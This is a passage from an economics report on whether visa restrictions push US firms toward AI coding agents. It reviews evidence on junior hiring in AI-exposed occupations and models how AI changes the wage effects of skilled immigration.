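The farm evidence suggests that tighter visa rules may push companies toward coding agents for software work. Conditions look similar to those in tomato farming, since coding agents are on sale and companies are using them alongside people. The Daily Star's *H-1B visa war will accelerate AI jobs reckoning*, a commentary on the $100,000 payment, predicts that a company with ten H-1B workers on a project might keep five and use AI for the rest. It also predicts more offshoring. Axios' *Trump's H-1B change, immigration crackdown could send jobs overseas* (2025) reported that employers were considering both AI and offshoring.

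The figures so far are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it. EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires* reports that in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, just after the payment took effect, H-1B filings fell from a year earlier by 34 percent at Amazon and by about half at Meta and Google. The companies may have filed fewer petitions because of the payment, because they were sending work abroad, or because coding agents had already reduced their need for programmers. In the last case, AI would be reducing demand for visas, the reverse of the hypothesis. Employers overall still filled the fiscal 2027 cap, so agents haven't eliminated demand for these workers.

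Researchers could directly test whether firms automate more when they are refused visas by using recent lottery records to compare how much winners and losers spend on coding agents. If the hypothesis is right, the losers should spend more.

Even if refusing visas does lead companies to automate, the effect will probably be smaller than it was on farms. Science and engineering jobs are about 5 percent of US employment, or roughly 8 million people, so a year's 85,000 capped visas add about 1 percent to that workforce. The end of the Bracero program removed a third of seasonal workers in the most dependent states. A grower also couldn't move a California field to Mexico, but a software company can send work to its office in Bangalore, which reduces its need to automate that work.

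Visa policy is even less likely to affect how fast companies develop better AI agents. Developers hope to sell agents to employers worldwide, so the salaries of workers refused visas by one country are a tiny part of the potential market. A visa cut might lead a particular company to adopt agents a year or two early, but it would probably have adopted them soon anyway.

### Do immigrants delay automation or build it?

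Some people generalize from the farms, arguing that abundant foreign labor lets employers put off modernizing. Acemoglu cites supporting evidence from the historian Mark Elvin, who argued that spinners in China abandoned an advanced fourteenth-century hemp-spinning wheel, and never used it for cotton, largely because labor was so cheap. The Bracero studies offer much stronger evidence because they cover employers who had cheap labor and then lost it.

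But braceros picked the crops and other people designed the harvesters, so ending the program left the inventors in place. Some H-1B workers maintain routine business software that an agent could soon handle, but others build the agents or write programs that automate work in insurance offices and hospitals. The gains that Abramitzky and colleagues found among customers of visa-using industries fit this second role. Admitting fewer programmers could therefore speed up the automation of programming while slowing automation in other fields.

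Cutting visas would also affect the supply of people who could build labor-saving technology in the United States. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) finds that foreign students who stay after graduating are the country's main source of highly skilled technical immigrants, and its surveys suggest that new restrictions would deter many students from coming. Those who stayed away couldn't build such technology in the United States, though the study doesn't measure its invention directly.

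The farm result probably applies to routine programming at large, established companies, which can afford AI agents and already have people to supervise them. It is a poor guide to skilled visas as a whole. Refusing these visas would add little pressure to automate, because they cover so few workers, but the loss of people who build the technology could be large. Refusing visas to engineers would therefore be an unreliable way for a government to speed up automation.

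## What AI has done to software jobs so far

Coding agents could matter for visa policy because they may change how many programmers companies want to hire from any country.

### How much of the H-1B program is software development

The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP) counted the labor condition applications that the Department of Labor certified for new H-1B jobs in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Software developers made up 23 percent of the positions across all employers and 60 percent at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined. Among those five companies, the share ranged from 40 percent at Apple, which also hires many hardware engineers, to 71 percent at Google. NFAP is an advocacy group, but the counts come from government files.

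The 23 percent is lower than the 65 percent of approved petitions that are for computer jobs because it covers only new jobs that employers filed under the title of software developer. The 65 percent counts renewals and covers every computer occupation, including systems analysts and testers. AI can do much of the work in those other occupations too, so 65 percent is probably the better guide to how much of the program AI could affect.

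NFAP also puts more than 80 percent of the five companies' new positions in occupations connected to AI, but those occupations include ordinary software developers and IT project managers. Most of the people these companies sponsor write software. Computer and information research scientist, the title closest to AI research, accounts for 6 percent of the positions at the five companies and about 17 percent at Meta.

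### What coding agents can do

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that AI systems' scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. The tools of 2023 mostly suggested code for a person to accept or correct. As of late 2026, agents often complete whole tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still decide what to build, and they check the result.

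If agents replace programmers, most of the effect on job figures should appear from 2025 onward. A fall in hiring during 2023 came too early for agents to have caused it directly, although some employers may have hired less because they expected agents to arrive.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that were in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do, using earlier researchers' ratings of each task, and split the ranking into fifths.

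Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. From a starting level of 100, that is a fall to 89 in the exposed occupations and a rise to 110 in the others, so the researchers say that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025.

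Older workers have not seen a comparable decline. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. AI has not caused visible mass unemployment, even in the occupations whose work it can do best.

Firms reduced the number of young people they employ by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in others. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and unexposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at technology companies.

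Software developers were a partial exception on pay. For a while after 2022, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. If employers stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, average pay in that age group would rise even if nobody got a raise. A shortage of new graduates would also reduce the number of young developers and raise their pay. In that case, employment would have fallen because of lower supply rather than lower demand. Immigration policy is an unlikely source of such a shortage, because the visa cap didn't change in those years.

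Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI is linked to employment. They used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on whether users in each occupation hand tasks over to Claude or work through them together. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment fell by about 10 percent more among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4 percent more among those aged 26 to 30, and close to zero more among people over 40. Working together was linked to slightly higher employment among people over 40 and had no clear link to employment among the young.

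Across occupations, more automation with AI is correlated with fewer junior workers. This is the best clue that AI itself is responsible, since few other explanations would predict it. But cause could run the other way, if people automate more where their employer has stopped giving them junior colleagues.

The 19 percent figure covers the whole exposed group, which includes bookkeepers, receptionists and customer service staff as well as programmers. Software development is among the occupations where employment of young workers fell, but leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the result.

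### Other reasons why junior hiring might have fallen

Several changes affected employers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, a tax change made software development more expensive, and remote work made it easier to hire abroad. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes after adjusting for some of these. It uses firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

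| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

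Interest rates seem to explain none of the gap, but the adjustment for them is weak for software. It is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, such as construction. Technology companies had another reason to struggle in 2022, because many relied on money from investors, which became scarce. The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that they stopped rising and then fell while the gap kept widening.

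The pandemic boom explains part of the fall. By mid-2020, employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office workers kept their jobs when others lost theirs. Relative employment has since dropped about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop had reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued. However, researchers outside the Stanford team have found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, so there may have been an earlier cause, with AI either adding to the decline or merely arriving after it began.

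Under the tax change that took effect in 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made each developer more expensive in the short run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this objection, and the one about excess hiring by technology firms, by excluding those firms and computer occupations. The gap stays about as large among the remaining workers. This is a good reply for the economy as a whole, but data on accountants and receptionists can't show whether young programmers lost out because of AI, the tax change or the excess hiring of 2021. All three probably contributed, but the data don't show how much each one did.

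Offshoring is the rival explanation to AI that matters most for visa policy, and the evidence on it is mixed. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, which companies can't easily send abroad. But software jobs are among the easiest to do from anywhere. Lambert and Schindler, two economists who used online professional profiles and job ads instead of payroll records, found that adjusting for remote work removes much of the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on their own data and still found the link, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Multinationals moved jobs abroad when they couldn't get visas, so some of the missing junior jobs at American software companies probably went to places like Bangalore.

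Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most. Accounting for the share of graduates in an occupation halves it, and in a larger sample of firms cuts it by more than two-thirds. Graduates may have fared worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

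The H-1B requires a degree, so the results for occupations where more than 70 percent of workers are graduates are directly relevant. In those occupations, employment of young workers fell overall, and jobs more exposed to AI did only slightly worse than less exposed ones. Young graduates are struggling to find work, but for the kinds of jobs that visas fill, the evidence that AI is the reason is weaker than the 19 percent figure suggests.

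The payroll sample may also be unrepresentative. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's records. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources are close, at about 21 and 23 points. The payroll figures are therefore more trustworthy for these industries, which employ much of the H-1B workforce, than for the country as a whole. The payroll sample also has very few firms with under ten employees, the size at which winning a visa lottery helped most.

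### France and Canada

French hiring records show the same pattern. *Generative AI*, published by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, combines government data on when employees start and leave permanent jobs with a survey of how firms use AI. According to the study's figures, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

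Departures fell too, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. For example, if one of the most exposed occupations used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, it would now hire 72 and lose 77. The number employed would fall by only five, although 28 fewer people were hired. Young people can therefore find it much harder to get a job while the total hardly changes. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

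The most exposed French occupations include translators, journalists and business analysts, so the study provides little evidence about programmers in particular. The closest French evidence on software comes from the Treasury, which noted in June 2026 that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that the total effect on employment can't yet be determined.

In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 found little evidence that AI is behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became widely available, whether or not the job is exposed to AI, and almost 90 percent of the firms that adopted AI report no change in employment. An earlier Statistics Canada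 study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew through December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. They couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States.

The Bank of Canada's findings are closer to the American result. Since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups have lost or left jobs at about the same rate. Because the decline in job-finding began in 2019, chatbots can't have caused all of it.

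The Canadian results are a reason to doubt that AI alone explains the American gap, since Canadian companies can buy the same tools, but AI could still have contributed. If American firms adopted the tools sooner, or used them for more of the work, the same effect might reach Canada later.

### Job ads and freelancers

Data on occupations can't show whether the companies that use AI are the ones hiring fewer people. *Is AI Leaving Young Workers Behind?* (Nurski, 2025) summarizes an American study that compared companies by whether they use AI. Junior hiring slowed at the firms that adopted AI from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. AI may not have caused the slowdown, though, because a company that is already cutting costs may both buy AI and stop recruiting.

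Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, for the World Bank, and Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, use American job ads to study how work itself is changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* used a language model to identify the tasks in each ad and judge which were "exposed", meaning AI could do or help with them. The share of exposed work in the ads has fallen. Employers advertising fewer exposed jobs accounted for 52 percent of the fall, and employers removing exposed tasks from jobs they still advertise accounted for 40 percent. Senior posts changed first, mainly because employers advertised different jobs, while junior posts changed both in which jobs were advertised and in the tasks they included.

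If the same is true of programming, a count of developers would miss some of the change, because a company might advertise for as many developers as before but ask them to do different work. Job ads are also a less reliable guide than they used to be. AI makes them easy to write, so employers may post jobs they don't much intend to fill.

The most direct evidence that companies are paying for AI instead of people concerns freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) uses records from Ramp, where Stevens works. Ramp sells software that businesses use to pay their bills, so it can see what each customer buys. The paper follows firms that were hiring through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, and compares their spending there with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic up to the third quarter of 2025.

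The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms using the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 no longer used them three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their AI spending the most. Stevens estimates that these firms spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, while firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less spent 30 cents more.

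The figure of three cents on the dollar probably overstates the saving. Stevens identified heavy users of freelancers by their spending in early 2022. Some of them must have been in the middle of unusually large projects and would have spent less afterwards even without AI. The heavy users spent even more at the end of 2021, so the decline may have started before ChatGPT. The AI figure also leaves out spending on Google and Microsoft, and the cost of the engineers a firm needs to make the tools useful.

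Freelance programming also differs greatly from an H-1B job. A company can drop a freelancer at the end of a task, but it hires a visa worker for three years and pays thousands of dollars in fees to do so. The freelance market is better seen as an early sign of which skills AI can replace. Stevens cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. Other research he cites found large declines in ads for coding work. Demand for programmers could therefore fall or hold up, depending on what they program.

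### Why junior posts matter for visas

Many foreign software engineers enter the American workforce as new graduates. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP) counts about 90,000 international students among the 114,000 full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, or 80 percent. Employers can enter these graduates in the H-1B lottery while they work on student work authorization, but graduates who can't find a first job have no employer to enter them.

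Applicants in the early lotteries were about 30 years old, though, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a small gap at ages 26 to 30, about 5 points, which could be chance. The typical visa applicant is at an age where AI has so far made little difference. But if companies offer fewer first jobs now, fewer foreign graduates will have an employer willing to sponsor them in two or three years, so the effect on applications should be delayed.

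Even then, a loss of junior jobs might not reduce the number of visas. In the early 2020s employers registered several times as many people as the cap allows, so they would still have filled every place with a fifth fewer registrations. Registrations have dropped since the $100,000 payment began, so the surplus is smaller, but USCIS still filled the cap for fiscal 2027. As long as the cap fills, a loss of junior jobs will mostly shift visas from new graduates to people with more experience. The new draw has a similar effect because it favors higher wage levels.

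Employers that skip junior hires would also lose a way to assess engineers. A year or more on student work permission lets a company see how good an engineer is before it pays to sponsor them. Without that period, it has to judge people from interviews. It also trains fewer of the experienced developers it will want in ten years, and may then look abroad for senior engineers, unless agents can do that work too by then.

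### Are employers asking for fewer visa workers?

There is little direct evidence on whether employers have cut their demand for H-1B workers in the jobs that AI does best. NFAP's counts of approved petitions for new workers provide some indirect evidence, and they almost entirely predate the $100,000 payment. Approvals at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from about 7,100 in fiscal 2024 to 8,600 in fiscal 2025, and at the chipmaker Nvidia from 376 to 563. Approvals at the seven largest Indian companies, which mostly do outsourced IT work, fell by 37 percent to 4,573.

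That is what one would expect if AI replaces routine programming and makes the engineers who build AI systems more valuable, but there are more ordinary explanations. Approvals at the Indian companies have fallen 70 percent since fiscal 2015, and about three-quarters of that fall had happened by fiscal 2024, when coding agents were still weak. Over that period these companies could send more work to India or hire more people locally. Officials also rejected more of their petitions in 2025, but rejection rates of up to 6 percent can't explain much of the fall.

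Visa approvals are a poor measure of demand because the cap fixes the total. When outsourcing companies enter fewer people in the lottery, everyone else's chances improve, so Amazon can win more visas even if its demand hasn't grown.

Labor condition applications would be a better source. No cap limits them, and each one lists the occupation and wage level, so researchers could check whether requests for entry-level programmers have fallen faster than requests for senior programmers or electrical engineers. The useful period is short, though, because agents became good at software work during 2025, and that September the $100,000 payment gave employers a separate reason to request fewer foreign workers.

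## How AI changes the wage effect of another skilled immigrant

Earlier findings on visas and pay may not hold once AI writes much of the software. That depends mostly on how readily employers replace developers with AI and how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. A small model combining these two factors can't forecast salaries, but it can show whether a past estimate should shrink, grow or stay the same.

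### A software industry with AI in it

In a simple model, an industry makes software with native developers, immigrant developers and AI. Native and immigrant developers combine into total developer labor with an elasticity of substitution *g*, which can be set to the lottery study's estimate of 4.3. Developer labor and AI combine into software with an elasticity of substitution *s*. Firms can buy as much AI as they like at the going price. Customers buy *h* percent more software when its price falls by one percent. The number of native developers is fixed, and pay adjusts until everyone has a job. Chopra and Mukherji (2025), in *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, model robots similarly, combining natives and immigrants into labor and then labor with machines.

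The elasticity of labor demand, *e*, is the percentage fall in developers hired when their pay rises by one percent:

*e* = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Here *a* is developers' share of the cost of making software. When their pay rises by one percent, software costs *a* percent more, so customers buy *a* × *h* percent less of it. Firms also switch some work to AI, and they switch more if AI is already a large part of their costs and can easily do what developers do.

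Now suppose the number of immigrant developers rises by *i* percent. If immigrants earn a share *m* of all developers' pay, total developer labor grows by *m* × *i* percent, and average pay has to fall by *m* × *i* / *e* percent for the industry to employ everyone. Native pay falls by less than the average because natives are now scarcer relative to immigrants, which is worth *m* × *i* / *g* percent to them. Putting the two together:

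change in native pay = *m* × (1/*g* − 1/*e*) × *i*

Native pay falls if *g* is larger than *e*, meaning firms can swap a native for an immigrant more easily than the industry can absorb extra developers.

### Ten percent more immigrants

Suppose immigrants earn 30 percent of developers' pay (*m* = 0.3) and *h* is 1.5. The table shows the wage effect of 10 percent more immigrant developers in an industry without AI (*a* = 1) and in two industries where AI accounts for 40 percent of costs (*a* = 0.6). AI is a close substitute for developers in one of these two industries (*s* = 5) and a strong complement in the other (*s* = 0.3). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses *s* = 5 as its example of easy substitution.

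| | No AI | AI as a substitute | AI as a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of labor demand (*e*) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.02 |
| Native developers' pay | −1.3% | −0.3% | −2.2% |
| Earlier immigrant developers' pay | −3.6% | −2.7% | −4.6% |
| Price of software | −2.0% | −0.6% | −1.8% |
| Software produced | +3.0% | +0.9% | +2.6% |
| AI used | none | −2.2% | +2.1% |

When AI substitutes for developers, firms use less of it as immigration makes developers slightly cheaper. The newcomers partly take over work that AI was doing, so native developers lose little. But for the same reason, the industry makes only 0.9 percent more software, and prices fall only slightly for customers.

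When AI complements developers, immigrant developers can't take over its work, so the industry can employ them only by selling more software. Developers' pay is only 60 percent of the cost of software, so it has to fall a long way before software gets much cheaper. Immigration therefore lowers native developers' wages more than it would have without AI.

In every column, immigrant developers already in the industry lose the most because they are the closest match for the newcomers. Much of what customers gain comes from these losses. Without AI, customers save about $2.00 on every $100 of software, with roughly $0.90 coming from native developers' pay and $1.10 from earlier immigrants' pay. The model leaves out any benefit from newcomers making other people more productive.

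The results depend on *h*, which nobody knows precisely. Bound and colleagues' data fit a value of about 1. Mahajan and colleagues used 2.92 for a single firm, where *h* should be higher because customers can go to a competitor.

| Change in native pay | No AI | AI as a substitute | AI as a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | −2.3% | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| *h* = 1.5 | −1.3% | −0.3% | −2.2% |
| *h* = 2.92 | −0.3% | −0.1% | −0.9% |

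The order of the columns never changes. The sizes also grow in proportion to *m*, which was about 0.4 among graduates at the firms in the 2007 lottery.

### When AI gets cheaper

Suppose instead that the number of developers stays the same and the price of AI falls by 20 percent. Developers' pay changes by (1 − *a*) × (*s* − *h*) / *e* percent for each one percent change in AI's price. For a 20 percent fall, this formula gives a pay decrease of about 10 percent if AI is a substitute and an increase of about 9 percent if AI is a complement. The formula is only accurate for small changes. Solving the model exactly gives an 11 percent decrease and a 10 percent increase.

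Cheaper AI can lower or raise developers' pay. Firms give more of the work to AI, which lowers demand for developers, but software also gets cheaper and customers want more of it, which raises demand for developers. Pay falls if *s* is larger than *h*, and rises if it is smaller. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* calls the second outcome a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something because technology has made it cheaper.

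Other models have different thresholds, mainly because they make different assumptions about how far total use of the work can expand. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, cheaper AI reduces demand for workers once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds 1. The threshold here is also 1 if customers' total spending on software never changes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a whole economy and finds that more AI lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms that hire both people and AI workers, and varies how strongly customers respond to price. AI did about a third of the work whether the demand elasticity was 1.5 or 4, but unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first case and only 0.7 points in the second, where firms grew enough to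 keep the people too.

Whether *s* exceeds *h* also determines how much immigration affects native pay. If it does, AI makes demand for developers more elastic, so each additional immigrant lowers native pay by less. Visa limits therefore protect developers least when AI threatens them most. In the substitute case, cheaper AI lowers native developers' pay by about 10 percent, while a 10 percent increase in immigrant developers lowers it by 0.3 percent. Even if every immigrant developer left, native pay would rise by only about 4 percent, compared with 22 percent in an industry without AI. A simple model is not reliable for such a drastic change, but the contrast shows why visa limits become less effective. If pay rises much, firms buy AI instead, just as tomato growers bought harvesters when pickers asked for higher pay.

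If AI complements developers, visa limits raise native developers' pay more than they used to. But AI is then also raising their pay, so they need less protection, and customers lose almost as much from the limits as they would without AI.

### Is AI a substitute for developers?

Nobody has measured *s* directly for software developers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity between workers and capital in the United States, but those are for traditional capital.

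The closest measurement supports the complement case. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the amount of code written by 741 percent and the number of finished changes submitted for review by 65 percent. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 20 percent.

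Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work needs the output of the previous stage plus some human effort. The drop-off from code to releases implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, so they are strong complements. If 1 percent more code normally lets a team complete 0.5 percent more changes, even unlimited code without more human effort would raise completed changes by only 26 percent, because people still have to check and combine the code.

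The estimate of 0.25 describes one stage of work feeding the next, not AI replacing a developer's whole job. It assumes that developers don't shift their time from writing code to reviewing it, which they presumably do, and it reflects tools that didn't handle releases. If agents learn to review and publish software reliably, they will remove the human bottleneck and become much closer substitutes for developers. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, new apps didn't increase total use, which suggests that customers may be slow to take up extra software. That would make *h* low, at least for consumer apps.

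Evidence for the substitute case comes from small, separate jobs, where Stevens found that AI was a very cheap replacement for freelancers. That finding doesn't determine *s*, which depends on how much work firms shift when the price changes. Stevens also notes that total demand for labor could still rise.

Firms that spend the most on AI also seem to be growing. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to records of their workforces. After adoption, employment rose by roughly 10 percent at the firms that spent most, and entry-level employment rose by 12 percent. Employment did not change significantly at firms that spent little. AI may be helping firms expand and hire, but firms that are about to grow may also buy more AI. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that job ads for software developers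 have grown faster than ads for other occupations over the last year. Such growth would be unlikely if AI were already a close substitute for developers in general, though it may partly reflect a recovery from the slump in technology hiring.

A single value of *s* would be misleading because developers do several kinds of work. AI seems to substitute for developers in writing well-specified code and to complement them in deciding what to build and checking that it works.

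For now, whether AI is a substitute or a complement makes little difference, because AI is still a small part of most employers' costs. More than half of the firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expect to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI this year, and the top tenth plan to spend at least $2,800. If a firm spends $2,800 on AI for a developer who costs it $150,000, AI is about 2 percent of the total. At that share, 10 percent more immigrants lower native pay in the model by 1.2 percent if AI is a substitute and 1.3 percent if it is a complement, almost the same as without AI. Software companies probably spend far more than the average firm, but a 40 percent share is a scenario for the future.

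### Where the model could go wrong

The model assumes that firms can buy any amount of AI at a fixed price, but AI runs on compute, which takes time to build and can run short. If the amount of AI available to the industry were fixed, immigration would lower native pay more in both cases. In the substitute case, newcomers couldn't displace any AI, and native pay would fall by 0.7 percent instead of 0.3. In the complement case, newcomers would have no extra AI to work with, and native pay would fall by 4.5 percent instead of 2.2.

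Pay also adjusts slowly, and employers rarely cut it. If developers' pay didn't move at all, a 20 percent fall in the price of AI would reduce the number of developers employed by about a third in the substitute case and increase it by about a tenth in the complement case. The payroll data on young workers look more like this fixed-pay scenario, since the change has come through hiring and base pay has hardly moved. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, too, firms that couldn't grow cut more jobs through reduced hiring than through layoffs. Employers also need time to reorganize work around a new tool, so AI is probably a weaker substitute in its first years than it will be later.

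The model has only one kind of developer, but AI may replace juniors while making seniors more productive. If so, an extra senior immigrant would enter the part of the market where newcomers lower pay most, while an extra junior would mainly compete with AI. Because the new visa draw favors higher wage levels, it may increase competition for experienced native developers and do little to help native graduates, who would also mainly compete with AI.

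The model also keeps native developers in their occupation. How much leaving would help them depends on whether AI is also reducing demand in other occupations.

### Which past estimates carry over

The lottery results for firms depend on the same comparison of elasticities, with *e* replacing *h* once a firm uses AI. In a firm that has Mahajan and colleagues' demand elasticity of 2.92, employs only graduates and gives immigrants 40 percent of the pay, ten percent more immigrants would reduce the number of native graduates by 1.5 percent without AI, 0.5 percent if AI is a substitute and 2.9 percent if it is a complement. The finding that winning a visa displaces few natives should therefore hold if AI replaces developers, but it is less certain if AI complements them.

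The other lottery result, that winning helps small firms stay open, should weaken if AI can substitute for skilled workers. A ten-person company that lost the 2007 draw might have had nobody to build its product, whereas one that loses today can give some of the work to an AI agent.

AI may also change *g*. If AI takes over the coding, more of the remaining work will be talking to customers and deciding what they need, where growing up in the country is an advantage. Natives and immigrants would then compete less directly, which would lower *g*. If *g* fell to 2 and AI were a substitute, 10 percent more immigrants would raise native pay by about 0.5 percent. AI that translates and drafts text could instead raise *g* by making language matter less. Nobody has tested either possibility.

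The gains that Abramitzky and colleagues found outside technical jobs and in customer industries look more vulnerable, because AI gives employers another way to get the visa workers' tasks done well. Good software helps a salesperson whether a person or AI writes it, so if AI can supply it without an extra engineer, hiring one adds less to the salesperson's pay. In that case, the estimated gain of about 1.2 percent per point of exposure should shrink. It could hold up or even grow if people remain the bottleneck in turning code into working products.

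Bound and colleagues in effect set *g* to infinity in their simulation, so natives get no benefit from being scarcer. With that assumption, native pay in the model here falls 2.0 percent without AI, 1.0 percent with AI as a substitute and 2.9 percent with AI as a complement. Their estimated loss for native computer scientists would therefore roughly halve if AI became a close substitute on the scale assumed here. AI also affects the spillover they relied on for most of the gains to other people, but the effect depends on who does the inventing.

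Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees*, uses a labor demand model to predict how employers would respond to a one-off fee for each visa. Borjas estimates that H-1B workers earn 15 percent less than comparable natives, and that the fee that would raise the most money is between $97,000 and $154,000. In this kind of model, employers choose between an immigrant and a native. If an AI agent can also do the job, fewer employers will pay a high fee. Fewer jobs may also move abroad for each refused visa than Glennon estimated, because some of them might go to AI instead.

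### When automation and immigration arrive together

Economists have a little direct evidence on workers who faced immigration and automation at the same time. It concerns industrial robots and mostly workers without degrees, so it is a better guide to how the two interact than to how large the effects on developers might be.

Bennett and Johnsen (2025), in *Intersecting Shocks*, studied Norwegian men who worked in construction in 2000. Robots were spreading through manufacturing, and some areas were more exposed because of their existing industries. In 2004 the European Union admitted eight Central and Eastern European countries, whose citizens could then work in Norway much more easily. Many went into construction, but some building trades require Norwegian credentials that are slow and costly for foreigners to get. By 2017 immigrants from the new member countries made up 22 percent of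 workers in the unlicensed trades and 7 percent in the licensed ones.

Between 2000 and 2015, earnings in the unlicensed trades fell by 3.6 percent for each additional robot per thousand workers in the area. Earnings in the licensed trades fell by 1.0 percent, which could be due to chance. The direct estimate of the difference is 2.8 percent, with a standard error of 1.2. The number of employed men didn't change. Men hit by both shocks were more likely to end up in service jobs, which pay about 35 percent less than blue-collar jobs, or at lower-paying employers. These moves explain about half of their additional loss.

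This result is consistent with the model, in which automation makes immigration matter less when it replaces workers, because the robots replaced factory workers rather than construction workers. Factory jobs are a natural alternative for construction workers, and the robots reduced the number of those jobs. They also pushed former factory workers to look for construction work just as immigrants were arriving. The price of a robot didn't limit how far builders' pay could fall, so both groups could drive it down.

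For software, the interaction may therefore be worst in the occupations next to programming. Developers who lose work to AI may turn to jobs such as data analysis or product management, and so will some immigrants. If AI is also shrinking those jobs, native developers have fewer alternatives. In Bound and colleagues' simulation, closing off other occupations roughly doubled the fall in computer scientists' pay.

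Licensing may have distorted the Norwegian comparison. License requirements keep out former factory workers who lack the right certificate as well as Polish builders, so some of the protection that Bennett and Johnsen attribute to less immigration may come from less competition from displaced Norwegians. The timing supports their explanation, because earnings in the two groups of trades moved together until 2004 and then diverged. But robot numbers were still rising then, so the timing alone can't rule out the effect of displaced Norwegians.

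Automation can also change where immigrants go. Chopra and Mukherji compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2015. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of the low-skilled immigrant population by 5.5 percentage points and that of the low-skilled native population by only 1.0. Immigrants left the affected areas and stopped moving there, which reduced competition for the natives who stayed. In Chopra and Mukherji's model, this reduces the loss in native wages only if immigrants and natives are easier to substitute for each other than labor and machines are, that is, if *g* is larger than *e*. Native wages fell by only 0.07 percentage points less in an area with a typical immigrant share than in one at the bottom quartile, and native employment did no better on average.

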